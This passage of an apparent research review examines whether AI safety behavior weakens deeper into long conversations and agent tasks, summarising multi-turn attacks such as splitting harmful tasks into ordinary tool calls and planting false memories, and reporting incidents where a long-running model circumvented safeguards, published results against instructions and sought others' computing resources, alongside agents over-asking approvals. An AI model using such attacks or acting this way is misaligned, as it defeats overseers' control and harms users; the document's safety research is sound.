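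The models also got worse at harmless tasks. At 200,000 tokens, GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless versions of the tasks had fallen from 80% to 40%, and Grok 4 Fast's had fallen to zero. Grok refused harmful tasks less often at that length, but it also completed fewer of them because it could no longer do the tasks. Refusal rates and completion rates therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether it became safer.

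An agent completes a harmful task only if it does not refuse and is able to do the work, so roughly

harmful tasks completed = (1 − refusal rate) × ability.

If the harmless score measures ability, multiplying it by the share of harmful tasks that GPT-4.1-nano doesn't refuse gives an estimate of how many it completes. The estimate is 0.80 × 0.95 = 76% without padding and 0.40 × 0.60 = 24% with 200,000 tokens of padding, which is close to the threefold drop the study measured. Lost ability reduces completion by a factor of 2 and extra refusals reduce it by a factor of about 1.6, so lost ability explains most of the apparent gain in safety. The estimate is rough because the study's harm score gives partial credit, even for steps an agent took before refusing.

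Loss of ability can also distort the refusal rate. A model that can no longer follow its task may fail to detect that the task is harmful, or may write an apology that a judge counts as a refusal. The researchers suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the added refusals.

The kind of padding and its position also mattered. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmful tasks fell least when the padding was fiction and most when it described other tasks. Scores for both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast fell more slowly when random padding came before the task, which left the instructions close to the point where the agent had to act. The position of the request also mattered in the chat experiments with harmless padding.

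Some refusals came only after the agent had made at least one tool call. They were a small share of refusals, but that share grew with padding, especially for Grok 4 Fast. A late refusal matters more for an agent than for a chat model, because the agent may already have gathered data or sent a message.

Padding lengthens an agent's context without adding steps to its task. The agent receives the padding as one block, so its context contains no long record of its own decisions, and it has not changed anything in its environment. *State-Induced Risk Amplification of AI Agents* proposes that an agent's actions can lead to risky states in which further risky actions become more likely. Experiments with padding cannot test that idea, so these results are evidence about the effect of context length but not about the effect of the number of steps an agent has taken.

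### Harmful tasks over many turns

*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) lengthened the interaction itself. It tested 13 models as agents in simulated workplaces, with tools for tasks such as sharing files. The dataset has more than 2,500 runs, averaging 14.7 turns. In one scenario, an employee asks for a summary of a confidential report, then asks the agent to send the report to an outside consultant, claiming that management has approved it. If the agent refuses, the simulated user tries another justification. A run counts as unsafe if the agent takes or enables an action that the workplace's policy forbids.

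The table gives the share of adversarial runs that ended unsafely under different turn limits. The last two columns show how often the agent initially refused the forbidden action and how many of those refusals it later abandoned.

| Model | 1 turn | 4 turns | 8 turns | Full length | Refused at first | Refusals abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 1% | 1% | 2% | 81% | 5% |
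| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 1% | 2% | 4% | 76% | 8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1% | 2% | 4% | 7% | 74% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 11% | 17% | 22% | 57% | 27% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12% | 24% | 33% | 41% | 36% | 47% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 18% | 35% | 47% | 58% | 20% | 60% |

A test limited to one turn would miss most of these failures. But a higher turn limit gives an agent more chances to fail, so the increase does not show that later turns are more dangerous. GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral Large 3 had at least half of their failures within four turns.

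Another result in the paper gives a different impression. None of the 16 unsafe runs failed in the first four turns, and it took until turn 11 for half of them to fail. Sixteen runs are too few to settle the timing, and they cannot be typical of the weaker models. The turn limits may also have changed the attacks. The simulated user is told the limit, so in a one-turn run it may ask for the forbidden action immediately instead of building up to it.

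The figures for abandoned refusals are imprecise for the strongest models. Claude Opus 4.6 is reported to have abandoned a refusal in 6% of all adversarial runs, but only 4% of its runs ended unsafely. Even if every unsafe run had begun with a refusal, it would have abandoned about 5% of its refusals, not the reported 8%. The figures for the three GPT-5.6 models have the same problem. The discrepancy is small compared with the gap between these models and Claude Haiku 4.5 or Mistral Large 3, so that gap is probably real.

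For the weaker models, abandoned refusals account for only a minority of failures. Mistral Large 3 ended 58% of adversarial runs unsafely but abandoned a refusal in only 12%, so in most of its unsafe runs it never refused at the start. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed in 41% of runs and abandoned a refusal in 17%.

As in the chat experiments, much of the risk depended on the simulated user's ability to react to replies. When the user kept sending messages but could not see the agent's replies, the share of unsafe runs fell from 22% to 11% for GPT-4o, from 58% to 37% for Mistral Large 3 and from 4% to 1% for Claude Opus 4.6.

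Asif and colleagues also gave the agents harmless tasks that closely resembled the harmful ones, which helps show whether an agent recognizes harm or is reluctant in general. Llama 3.3 70B completed 98% of the harmless tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 only 74%, so general reluctance may explain part of Claude's low failure rate. Mistral Large 3 wrongly refused 32% of them, but it also took forbidden actions more often than any other model.

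These interactions are long by the standards of safety benchmarks but short compared with real agent sessions. Even the attack with the most tool calls averaged only 23 per run. The results therefore provide little evidence about an agent that has worked alone for hundreds of steps.

### Harmful tasks in harmless pieces

More turns also let a user hide what a task is for. In *Unsafer in Many Turns*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 365 harmful tasks involving files, databases, a web browser, a command line and the note-taking service Notion. They had a language model rewrite each request as two to seven messages, most of which looked harmless on their own. Splitting the requests this way raised the share of tasks completed by an average of 16 percentage points across six models. The share rose from 45% to 72% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 14 points, to 51%, for GPT-5.2. DeepSeek-V3.2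 had the smallest increase, 9 points, but the highest final share, 89%.

Li and colleagues counted a refusal at any turn as a refusal of the whole task. The rewritten tasks therefore gave the models more chances to refuse, yet every model refused less often, so the number of chances can't explain the drop. The result still doesn't isolate the effect of depth, because rewriting the tasks also disguised them.

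In a further test on 70 tasks, the researchers kept the original messages and inserted simple, unrelated tasks between them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed more of the harmful tasks as the number of turns grew. It completed even more when the researchers instead split the harmful task into more pieces, so disguising the task had an effect beyond that of adding turns. The results with inserted tasks suggest that spacing out the pieces weakens refusal even when the pieces stay the same. However, the inserted tasks also added tokens and examples of the agent doing what the user asked, and either could have contributed. The test covered only one model.

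The agents' loss of ability also affects these results. About 14% of all multi-turn runs ended in neither completion nor refusal, and technical errors caused 74% of those. More capable agents might have completed some of those harmful tasks.

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLAB*, compared five kinds of attack on agents, each allowed several turns. The first two in the table come from the user, and the other three from material the agent reads, such as emails and web pages.

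| Attack | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuading the agent to do a harmful task | 59.8% | 46.2% | 27.2% |
| Dividing the task into ordinary tool calls | 94.6% | 95.9% | 73.3% |
| Gradually shifting the agent's goal | 73.7% | 15.8% | 5.3% |
| Adding a harmful task to a harmless one | 21.5% | 43.1% | 0.0% |
| Planting false memories | 51.3% | 67.3% | 38.8% |

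Dividing the task worked best against all three models. Jiang and colleagues included only harmful tasks that GPT-5.1 consistently refused when asked outright, so its 94.6% result shows that it failed to refuse those same tasks when each request looked like ordinary work.

Spreading an attack over several turns did not always help the attacker. Adding a harmful task gradually rather than in a single message raised the attack success rate from 2.1% to 21.5% against GPT-5.1, but only from 41.0% to 43.1% against Gemini 3 Flash. The rate stayed at zero against Claude Sonnet 4.5. If safety behavior generally weakened with each turn, the increases should have been more consistent.

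*Helpful to a Fault* (2026) also found that agents completed more AgentHarm tasks when an automated adversary split each task into stages and adapted its follow-up messages than when it used a single prompt. These studies show that multi-turn attacks work well against agents. They are weaker evidence that refusal weakens later in a conversation or task, because the later requests are also harder to recognize as harmful.

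### Notes from harmless tasks

Some agents save notes from finished tasks and add the most relevant ones to the prompt for a new task, without changing the model's weights. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents collect notes only from harmless tasks, then tested the agents on harmful ones.

In their longest experiment, an agent based on Qwen3-32B took more than 800 steps, and its attack success rate rose from about 52% to just over 55%. Each step appears to be a whole task, so the experiment measures the effect of learning from more tasks, not of getting further into one session. The increase is also small. With 657 test cases, a single rate near 52% has a margin of error of almost 4 percentage points, although repeated tests during the experiment showed the rate staying above its starting point.

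The effects were larger in other tests. On BrowserART, a set of 100 harmful browser tasks, notes raised the attack success rate from 37% to 51% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 22% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the researchers replaced the notes with extra system instructions of the same length, the rates were 38% and 17%. This suggests that the content of the notes caused the increase, rather than the added length. But the longer instructions included clarifications and constraints that might have made the agents more careful.

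The notes mostly described how to complete tasks, and retrieving more of them at once made the agents less safe. This resembles the effect of examples in a many-shot prompt, even though the notes contained no harmful behavior. When the agents also saved notes from harmful tasks they had refused, their safety declined less, but they completed fewer harmless tasks.

Some of the apparent loss of safety in these results was a gain in ability, which skews them in the opposite direction from the padding experiments. Annotators examined cases in which notes had turned a safe outcome into an unsafe one. In a benchmark of household tasks, 18% to 39% of these cases, depending on the model, occurred mainly because the notes had corrected the format of the agent's output, so the agent could complete a task that had previously failed because of formatting errors.

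### From chat to tools

An agent that fails to refuse at step 50 may have been just as likely to fail at step 1. Safety training that works in chat may transfer poorly to tool use. If so, a study that compared late agent steps with ordinary chat replies would find more failures in the agent steps even if refusals hadn't weakened during the task.

Agents often carry out harmful tasks on the first request. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 45% of Li and colleagues' harmful tasks when it received each one in a single message. When Zhao, Zhang and colleagues tested seven models on BrowserART, attacks succeeded 17% to 65% of the time, depending on the model, before the models had any notes. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded safely every time when Fu and colleagues tested it with openly harmful requests in long texts. But those were different requests, and a model may not see that deleting a folder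 or changing a database record is harmful unless it understands the consequences.

A proper test would give the same model the same request with and without tools. Asif and colleagues came fairly close by comparing their full simulation with a text-only version that kept the conversation and policies but did not carry the effects of the agent's actions from turn to turn. All 13 models did worse in the full simulation.

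| Model | Unsafe runs, text only | Unsafe runs, full simulation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 22% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% | 41% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 44% | 58% |

For GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral Large 3, the text-only failure rate was at least two-thirds of the rate in the full simulation, so most of their failures did not require a working environment. The comparison probably understates the difference between chat and tool use, because even the text-only model had to act as a workplace assistant under a policy. It may also overstate how much of the difference is due to poor transfer, because the full simulation offers more ways to fail, such as when an earlier action makes a later one unsafe. *HAICOSYSTEM* (2024) also found that agents with malicious simulated users were more prone to safety problems when tools were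 involved, but the models it tested are now old.

Judging an agent only by its final reply, a method designed for chat, can make the agent look safer than it is. When Asif and colleagues judged runs this way, they missed 22% of the unsafe ones. An agent can write a cautious reply after it has already done something unsafe, such as sharing a file.

Li and colleagues argue that safety training concentrates on harmful text and neglects harmful uses of tools. The open training mixtures, which have thousands of safety examples and hundreds of thousands of tool-use examples, are consistent with that. If so, safety supervision would be sparse for tool use rather than at a particular depth into a reply, conversation or task.

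Their defense has an agent try risky uses of a new tool in a sandbox and write notes about the dangers. The researchers then add these notes to the agent's context. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this cut completion of harmful tasks from 45% to 10% when the task came in one message, and from 72% to 22% when it came in several. The agent refused none of 170 harmless tasks, with or without the notes. Since the notes did not change the model's weights, many of the original failures probably occurred because the agent did not recognize a dangerous action, rather than because it lacked any trained tendency to refuse one.

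To measure the effect of depth, researchers need to compare an agent's later steps with its own first step, because an agent can start out less safe than a chat model and still become safer as it works. For example, *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* found that Qwen3-4B became safer with depth on two benchmarks.

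## Failures that developers found in long chats and long-running agents

Experimenters usually have to simulate long sessions, but developers can study real ones. OpenAI has twice reported safety failures in real sessions, first in ChatGPT conversations with people in distress and later in an agent that worked alone for very long periods. OpenAI mentions no adversary in either case, whereas most laboratory tests of long conversations used a simulated adversary to push the model toward failure.

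### Crisis conversations in ChatGPT

OpenAI gave the first account in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 26, 2025), after several people had used ChatGPT during acute crises. Since early 2023, OpenAI had trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions and respond with empathy. It said that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges, and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation gets longer. For instance, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but give an answer that violates the safeguards many messages later.

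A conversation doesn't change a model's weights, so the model keeps its training, but that training can have less effect on later replies. OpenAI didn't say why this happens, how often it happens, or how long a chat typically is when it does. ChatGPT also has classifiers that block some harmful replies, and OpenAI acknowledged that they sometimes underestimate how serious a text is. A harmful answer that reached a user late in a chat had therefore got past both the model's training and the classifiers.

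Two months later, OpenAI published figures in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). It estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in long conversations that were based on real situations and chosen because models were likely to fail in them. A chart compared the August version of GPT-5, ChatGPT's default model, with the October 3 update in long conversations where the user asks for suicide or self-harm instructions. According to Aigazine, a news site that described the chart, the August version became less safe as conversations grew longer, while the October version stayed near 100%. In the chart's caption, OpenAI describes the October version as safer and better at staying safe over long conversations.

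So a widely used model did become less safe as conversations grew longer, and a version released seven weeks later largely avoided the problem. It is less clear how safe the new version was, because OpenAI did not define "reliability". If the 95% refers to whole conversations, nearly all of them are free of failures. But it could also refer to single replies, and if 5% of those fail independently, only about 8% of conversations with 50 replies contain no failure.

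It is also unclear how much of the improvement was specific to long conversations. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the same two versions on 13 categories of difficult content, and the October version scored higher in 12 of them, including harassment and personal data. A general improvement in safety would also have raised the scores in long conversations. When a model scores near 100% at every length, a decline is also hard to detect.

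The update's implications for the sparse-supervision hypothesis depend on the length of its training examples. Clinicians wrote ideal responses to prompts about mental health, among other contributions, but OpenAI did not say whether the training examples included long conversations. If they did, the improvement would support the idea that models need feedback at the depth where they fail. If the examples were short, it would show that training on short exchanges can carry over to long ones.

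### Changes to the model and changes around it

OpenAI can also make ChatGPT safer without changing the model, by changing the software around it. Some of its published results reflect both kinds of change. For example, OpenAI estimated that unwanted replies about suicide and self-harm fell by 65% as it introduced the updated model and additional safeguards, so that figure doesn't measure the model's improvement alone. The table lists the main changes relevant to long or repeated conversations.

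| Change | What it alters | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Routing, announced September 2025 | Which model replies | No figure in the announcement |
| GPT-5 update, October 2025 | The model | Over 95% reliability in difficult long conversations |
| Training on warning signs, May 2026 | The model | Safe responses in long conversations up 50% for suicide and self-harm, 16% for harm to others |
| Safety summaries, May 2026 | What the model reads, and how it uses it | Safe responses across conversations up 39% for suicide and self-harm, 52% for harm to others |

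In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), OpenAI described a plan under which the system can pass a conversation to a reasoning model when it detects signs of acute distress, whichever model the user chose. OpenAI's reason was that its reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the system decides this for each message and that the switch is temporary.

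Routing a chat to a second model leaves the original model just as likely to fail in a long chat. It helps only if the system detects the user's distress and the second model handles the same history better. The second model may not always do so, since some models in the simulated investment fund continued the drift that another model had started.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a change to the model and an addition to the system. OpenAI revised its policies and training so that ChatGPT would notice warning signs that emerge over a conversation and use them to interpret later requests. Jamil and Schmitt had tested much the same skill with medical conversations in which a harmless-looking question was risky only because of what the user had said earlier.

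OpenAI added safety summaries, which are short factual notes about earlier signs of serious risk. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them, and ChatGPT can use them in a later conversation. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. It also trained ChatGPT to use them carefully, so even the summaries involved some change to the model.

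The gains within long conversations probably come mainly from the training, because OpenAI designed the summaries to carry information between conversations. But OpenAI credits the gains to the updates as a group and doesn't report how often responses were safe before them. If the 50% gain is relative, safe responses could have risen from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

The gains across conversations address a different problem from safety behavior weakening later in a chat. If a user mentions violent intentions in one chat and asks a related question in another, the second chat may be only one turn long. Without a summary of the first chat, the model lacks the information that makes the question dangerous, however well its safety training works over many turns.

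These summaries remind the model of earlier warning signs, much as restoring the rules reminded agents of them after their histories had been compacted. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without them. That comparison did not test the new training, which could still have made ChatGPT more cautious in harmless conversations.

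Anthropic tests Claude without its usual system prompt to see more clearly how the model itself tends to handle conversations about suicide and self-harm. Some of these tests use only a single message, so they measure behavior only at the first turn.

### A model built for very long tasks

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures in an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI had announced about two months earlier that this model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. During limited internal use, the model often kept looking for ways around restrictions that had made earlier models stop and return to the user. In one case, it published results outside the company against its instructions.

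OpenAI's existing evaluations had not caught this behavior before deployment. The company paused access to the model and built new evaluations from the incidents. It found that better results on these evaluations led to safer behavior in later use. OpenAI also gave users more ways to inspect long sessions. It added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions, because steps that look acceptable individually can lead to an outcome nobody would have approved. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

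In the result most relevant to depth, OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs. When it trained the model to remember them better, the model "remained aligned through longer rollouts" (runs). This agrees with the experiments in which recovery examples made models safer further into a reply. It also suggests that some failures late in a task come from a weakness that training can reduce.

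But OpenAI published no figures for this result, such as how long the runs were, how often the model forgot an instruction, or how much longer it stayed aligned after training. It also published no ablations, which are experiments that remove one change at a time to measure its effect. One useful ablation would give another copy of the model the same amount of instruction training, but only on short tasks. If that copy also stayed aligned for longer, the benefit would not depend on training on long runs.

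The monitor also makes the results of redeployment harder to interpret. OpenAI reported no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks after it restored limited access. That may be due to the training, the monitor or the limits on access.

OpenAI also replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. The comparison is imperfect because the model did not necessarily repeat its original behavior in each replay. The model still took some unwanted actions, such as trying to access other employees' computing resources without a good reason. If the replays used the version with the additional training, that training had not removed the tendency to take such actions, but OpenAI did not say which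 version it used.

Better memory for instructions should help most with standing rules, such as an instruction the agent read hours earlier to keep results private. OpenAI's result, like Gamage's experiment with the policy file, is therefore better evidence about how agents lose track of rules than about whether trained refusals weaken.

### Persistence as an explanation

OpenAI attributes much of the problem to persistence, the model's ability to keep working toward a goal through repeated attempts. In one incident, the model took an hour to find a way past a restriction. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task. Their safety training may have been no better than the new model's, since a less capable model can look obedient because it gives up easily.

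If each attempt to get past a restriction has a 1% chance of success, a model that stops after one attempt will succeed 1% of the time, and a model that makes 200 attempts will succeed about 87% of the time. OpenAI could therefore see far more incidents with a new model than with an old one because the new model makes more attempts, even if safety behavior doesn't weaken during a task.

Persistence does not explain why the model tried to get around the restriction. It could have looked just as persistently for a permitted solution or asked the user for access. A capable agent needs to keep working when a method fails, but it also needs to recognize when a failure means that it lacks permission. The incidents therefore suggest that the model did not respect some limits it should have, and that it had also become better at getting past them.

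Poor memory can explain only some of these failures. When the model published its results, it was following a public benchmark's instructions to submit them publicly, although the user had told it to share them only inside the company. It may have forgotten the user's instruction or given it too little weight. In another case, the model stated in its reasoning and in its comments to the user that it was circumventing a safeguard. It evidently knew about the safeguard, so training it to remember instructions would not obviously have prevented that incident.

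Some training may encourage this behavior. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) notes that cybersecurity evaluations create selection pressure toward persistence and working around obstacles. If a developer rewards a model for completing such tasks, the model can receive plenty of feedback late in a run, but that feedback favors getting past obstacles, so adding more of it would make the problem worse.

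Anthropic's incidents are consistent with this explanation. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of cases in which its models took misaligned actions during cybersecurity exercises. The models kept trying to solve the exercises and did not pursue other goals. In some cases they tried to stop the task. Anthropic also edited one transcript to make the setting look less like a simulation. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm was now more likely but still attacked, much as models far into a harmful reply can recognize the danger and continue.

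These cases don't show whether the models would have behaved better earlier in the task. To test that, a developer could present the same restriction at step 5 in some runs and at step 500 in others, with the same task still to finish. If persistence is the whole explanation, the agent should try to get around the restriction about equally often in both, but if its safety behavior weakens with depth, it should try more often at step 500. The developer should count attempts as well as successes, because a more capable agent may succeed more often without trying more often. OpenAI did not report such a comparison.

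Some long-running agents have the opposite problem. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide for developers, warns that the model sometimes ends a turn before a long task is finished, more often at lower effort settings. The model may stop at an ordinary obstacle such as a timeout, list the remaining work, or offer to continue. The guide suggests adding an instruction to be persistent. It also has advice on "caution that builds up", for agents that ask for unnecessary approvals or hold back routine work.

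Making an agent more persistent in general could reduce early stopping but also make the agent more likely to work around a restriction. A timeout and a denied request can both appear to an agent as a failed tool call, but usually only the timeout justifies another attempt. The agent therefore needs examples that teach it to tell the two apart, which rewarding it only for finishing the task would not provide.

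### Developers' results by length

Studying depth requires results like the chart in OpenAI's October 2025 post, which tracks safety over the length of a conversation. That chart covers only requests for suicide and self-harm instructions. The addendum to the GPT-5 system card covers many more kinds of harm but does not break down its scores by conversation length.

Reports about agents often sort failures by type of action. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) groups cases into four categories. Three involve getting past a technical or access limit, and the fourth involves submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic said the cases it identified had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than its earlier cybersecurity incidents.

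These categories describe what went wrong, but they don't show whether failures became more likely later in a run. To find out, Anthropic would have to calculate the rate of first failures at each step, by recording the step at which each failure happened and counting the runs that reached that step without one.

At least one of Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, has separate sections for harmful requests in a single turn and for tests over several turns. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 found that the model's behavior over several turns was similar to that of its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8. Adding safety instructions to the system prompt improved both single-turn and multi-turn results, so an instruction at the start of the context can evidently still help in later turns.

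In September 2026, Anthropic reported somewhat worse single-turn results in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, while multi-turn results were about level with those of Claude Mythos 5. A model's handling of single requests can therefore change without affecting its multi-turn score. But neither score shows how safety changes from one turn to the next. A model that fails occasionally throughout a conversation could get the same multi-turn score as one that fails only near the end.

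The newer system card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 covers many behaviors that matter in long tasks. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists its sections on impossible tasks, sandbox escapes and behavior during pilot use, among others. An impossible task tests persistence well because the model should eventually stop. Recording when the model stops, and whether it first tries to get around a restriction, would help distinguish useful persistence from a failure to respect limits.

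## Whether failure becomes likelier or exposure accumulates

Not every falling curve in these experiments shows that safety behavior weakens with depth, because some may fall only because the model had more chances to fail. The clearest evidence of weakening comes from tests in which a researcher sets up the context and examines a single reply, such as prefill tests and many-shot prompts. The model has one chance to fail in these tests and no earlier failures of its own to build on. Llama-2-7B-Chat failed more often after longer prefills, and extra chances could not explain the rise, though the extra harmful text might.

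Conversations and agent tasks are harder to interpret because the model has to get through the earlier turns or steps itself without failing. The safe rate can fall even if the risk at each turn or step stays the same, as it did for the hypothetical agent with a constant 2% risk.

### A falling safe rate from constant risks

Suppose that an unsafe reply follows a safe one with probability p, and a safe reply follows an unsafe one with probability q. If sₜ is the share of replies that are safe after t further turns, then

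sₜ₊₁ = (1 − p)sₜ + q(1 − sₜ) = q + (1 − p − q)sₜ.

The share stops changing when as many conversations recover as fail, which happens at s* = q / (p + q). Subtracting s* from both sides shows that the distance from s* shrinks by a factor of 1 − p − q each turn, so

sₜ = s* + (s₀ − s*)(1 − p − q)ᵗ.

If every conversation starts safe and both probabilities are 5%, the safe rate after t turns is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9ᵗ. It falls from 100% to 67% after 10 turns and then approaches 50%, even though the model is no easier to push into a failure at turn 10 than at turn 1.

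Constant chances of failure and recovery can also reproduce the main figures that Salmani and Lewis report. For GPT-OSS-20B and the medical request, a 16% chance of failing after a safe reply and a 6% chance of recovering after an unsafe one would almost exactly reproduce the safe rates at the sixth and fifty-first replies. The other five combinations of model and request need failure chances of 12% to 18% and recovery chances of 3% to 9%.

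The published rates therefore can't rule out constant risks, but the fit doesn't show that the risks were constant, because two adjustable numbers can usually fit two later points. With these values, the safe rate would be almost level by the twentieth reply, whereas Salmani and Lewis describe a further decline near the end of the conversations. The risk may have risen late, or some conversations may have had lower risks all along and taken longer to fail.

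Salmani and Lewis labeled every reply, so they could calculate both first failures and recoveries. They recommend that evaluations consider both, but published only the safe rate at each depth. They withheld the conversation logs to limit misuse.

### First failures in TAF-MED

Jamil and Schmitt counted the conversations with each possible sequence of three labels, so first-failure rates can be calculated. Of the 2,915 conversations with a fully safe first reply, 1,565 had an unsafe second reply, a rate of 53.7%. Of the remaining 1,350, 224 had an unsafe third reply, a rate of 16.6%. The first-failure rate fell by more than two-thirds.

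A partial disclosure, the middle label, is not counted as a failure in these figures. Of the 1,350 remaining conversations, 258 had a partial disclosure in the second reply, and 36.0% of those failed at the third, compared with 12.0% of those whose second reply was fully safe. Counting partial disclosures as failures raises the two first-failure rates to 62.5% and 21.8%. In a sample of 400 conversations labeled by physicians, the rates are about 55% and 11%. The fall from the first rate to the second is large under all three methods, and it appears in every model.

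| Model | Failed at second reply | Failed at third reply, if not at second |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 21.5% | 3.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 34.8% | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43.7% | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8% | 22.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 63.3% | 20.8% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 66.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.1% | 37.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.9% | 65.9% |
| All models | 53.7% | 16.6% |

The drop in the failure rate doesn't show that the models became more careful, because it can occur even when each conversation's risk stays the same. Suppose that half of all conversations have a 90% chance of failing at each follow-up, and the other half have a 10% chance. At the first follow-up, 50% fail. Only a tenth of the survivors are from the high-risk half, so just 18% of the survivors fail at the second follow-up. This is close to the observed pattern.

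In general, if each conversation has its own constant risk h, with average m across conversations, the first-failure rate is m at the first follow-up and

m − Var(h) / (1 − m)

at the second. The variance is never negative, so differences in fragility can only lower the rate. A falling first-failure rate is thus weak evidence that a model becomes safer with depth. A rising one is much better evidence that it becomes less safe, provided that the later requests are no harder to refuse.

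About a quarter of the fall in TAF-MED comes from differences between models, and the rest happened within models. The surviving conversations include many with Grok and few with Gemini. If every model had kept its second-reply failure rate, this change in the mix would have lowered the overall rate from 53.7% to 44.7%.

Even for a single model, some scenarios may draw unsafe replies more easily than others, or the final question may have been easier to refuse. The mix of follow-up types alone explains little. Jamil and Schmitt used a similar mix at the second and third turns, and applying the second-turn failure rates to the third-turn mix gives 53.8%, almost the same as the overall second-turn rate. But questions of the same type can differ. Educational questions drew unsafe replies 75.5% of the time at the second turn and 48.4% at the third, even though the later figure includes conversations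 that had already failed. Asking again may also have made the models more likely to refuse.

The sequences do show that a single pair of constant probabilities can't describe these conversations. In the two-state example, the next reply depends only on the latest one. In TAF-MED, after an unsafe second reply, the third was fully safe 25.9% of the time if the first had been safe and 9.1% if the first had been unsafe. The difference was in the same direction for all eight models. Either some scenarios are persistently harder for a model, or two unsafe replies make recovery harder than one does.

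Randomly swapping the two follow-ups would help separate these explanations. Each question would then appear equally often at both turns, so the questions could not cause a difference between turns. Fragile conversations would still drop out first, so a researcher would also need to put the same safe replies in every conversation before the final question. Jamil and Schmitt suggest a fixed safe first reply for a similar reason.

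### Survival analyses and their clocks

Statisticians use survival analysis to study the time until an event, such as a death or a machine breakdown. It can include censored runs, which end before the event happens. The Kaplan–Meier curve is the usual estimate of the share that survives to each point. It equals one minus cumulative failure, and each first-failure rate used to calculate it is based on the runs still at risk at that point.

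*SaFeR-Steer* (2026), a paper on safety training for models that read images, applies this method to dialogues of up to ten turns. It uses a strict standard, under which a dialogue fails at the first reply that scores below 2 on a scale from −3 to 3. The share of dialogues without a failure fell quickly for the base models, often below 50%, and stayed higher for the trained models at both sizes tested, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The paper concludes that training moved failures to later turns or prevented them within the ten turns. But a model would also fail later on average if its risk were lower by the same amount at every turn. Showing that training specifically helped late turns would require comparing the first-failure rates turn by turn.

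The result of a survival analysis also depends on its unit of time. *Helpful to a Fault* uses attack strategies as the unit. An automated adversary tries up to ten plans for each harmful task, with up to ten turns per plan, and stops once one succeeds. For Qwen3-Next, the score for completing harmful tasks was 35.1% with a single prompt, 67.8% with up to five strategies and 72.7% with up to ten. These curves measure how quickly an adversary finds a weakness by retrying, not how the agent changes within a conversation.

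TAF-MED mixes easy aims with hard ones. The paper's regression avoids this problem when it compares languages, because it gives each harmful aim its own baseline risk. A study of depth could similarly run each scenario many times and check whether the risk rises within scenarios.

*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) estimates how many times someone would have to sample replies to the same prompt before getting an unsafe one. Every reply comes at the first turn, so depth is not a factor. For an aligned model, the chance that a reply is unsafe might be one in a million. Ten samples would almost never include an unsafe reply, but a million independent samples would include at least one 63% of the time.

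For agents, the number of steps may be the wrong measure of exposure. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) counts only safety-critical opportunities, the points at which an agent could break a constraint that still applies. An agent with a 2% risk of violation at each opportunity might meet one opportunity every ten steps early in a task and one every two steps later. Its average risk per step would then rise from 0.2% to 1%, although it handles each opportunity equally well. The paper also proves that, even if the risk per opportunity never rises, a violation becomes certain in the long run as long as that risk stays above some fixed positive level and the opportunities never stop.

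*TRACE* gives a related upper limit on the chance that a conversation contains at least one failure. The limit is the sum of the unsafe rates at each turn, and it holds however the turns influence one another. In TAF-MED that sum exceeds 100%, so the limit is uninformative. If replies had failed independently at the observed rates, 87% of conversations would have contained a failure, but only 71.6% did, because failures clustered in the same conversations.

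### Evidence from ordinary tasks

Researchers have studied the timing of failures more closely for ordinary tasks than for safety. Their work measures whether agents succeed, and an agent that makes more mistakes late in a task does not necessarily become more willing to cause harm. But both kinds of study face the same statistical problems.

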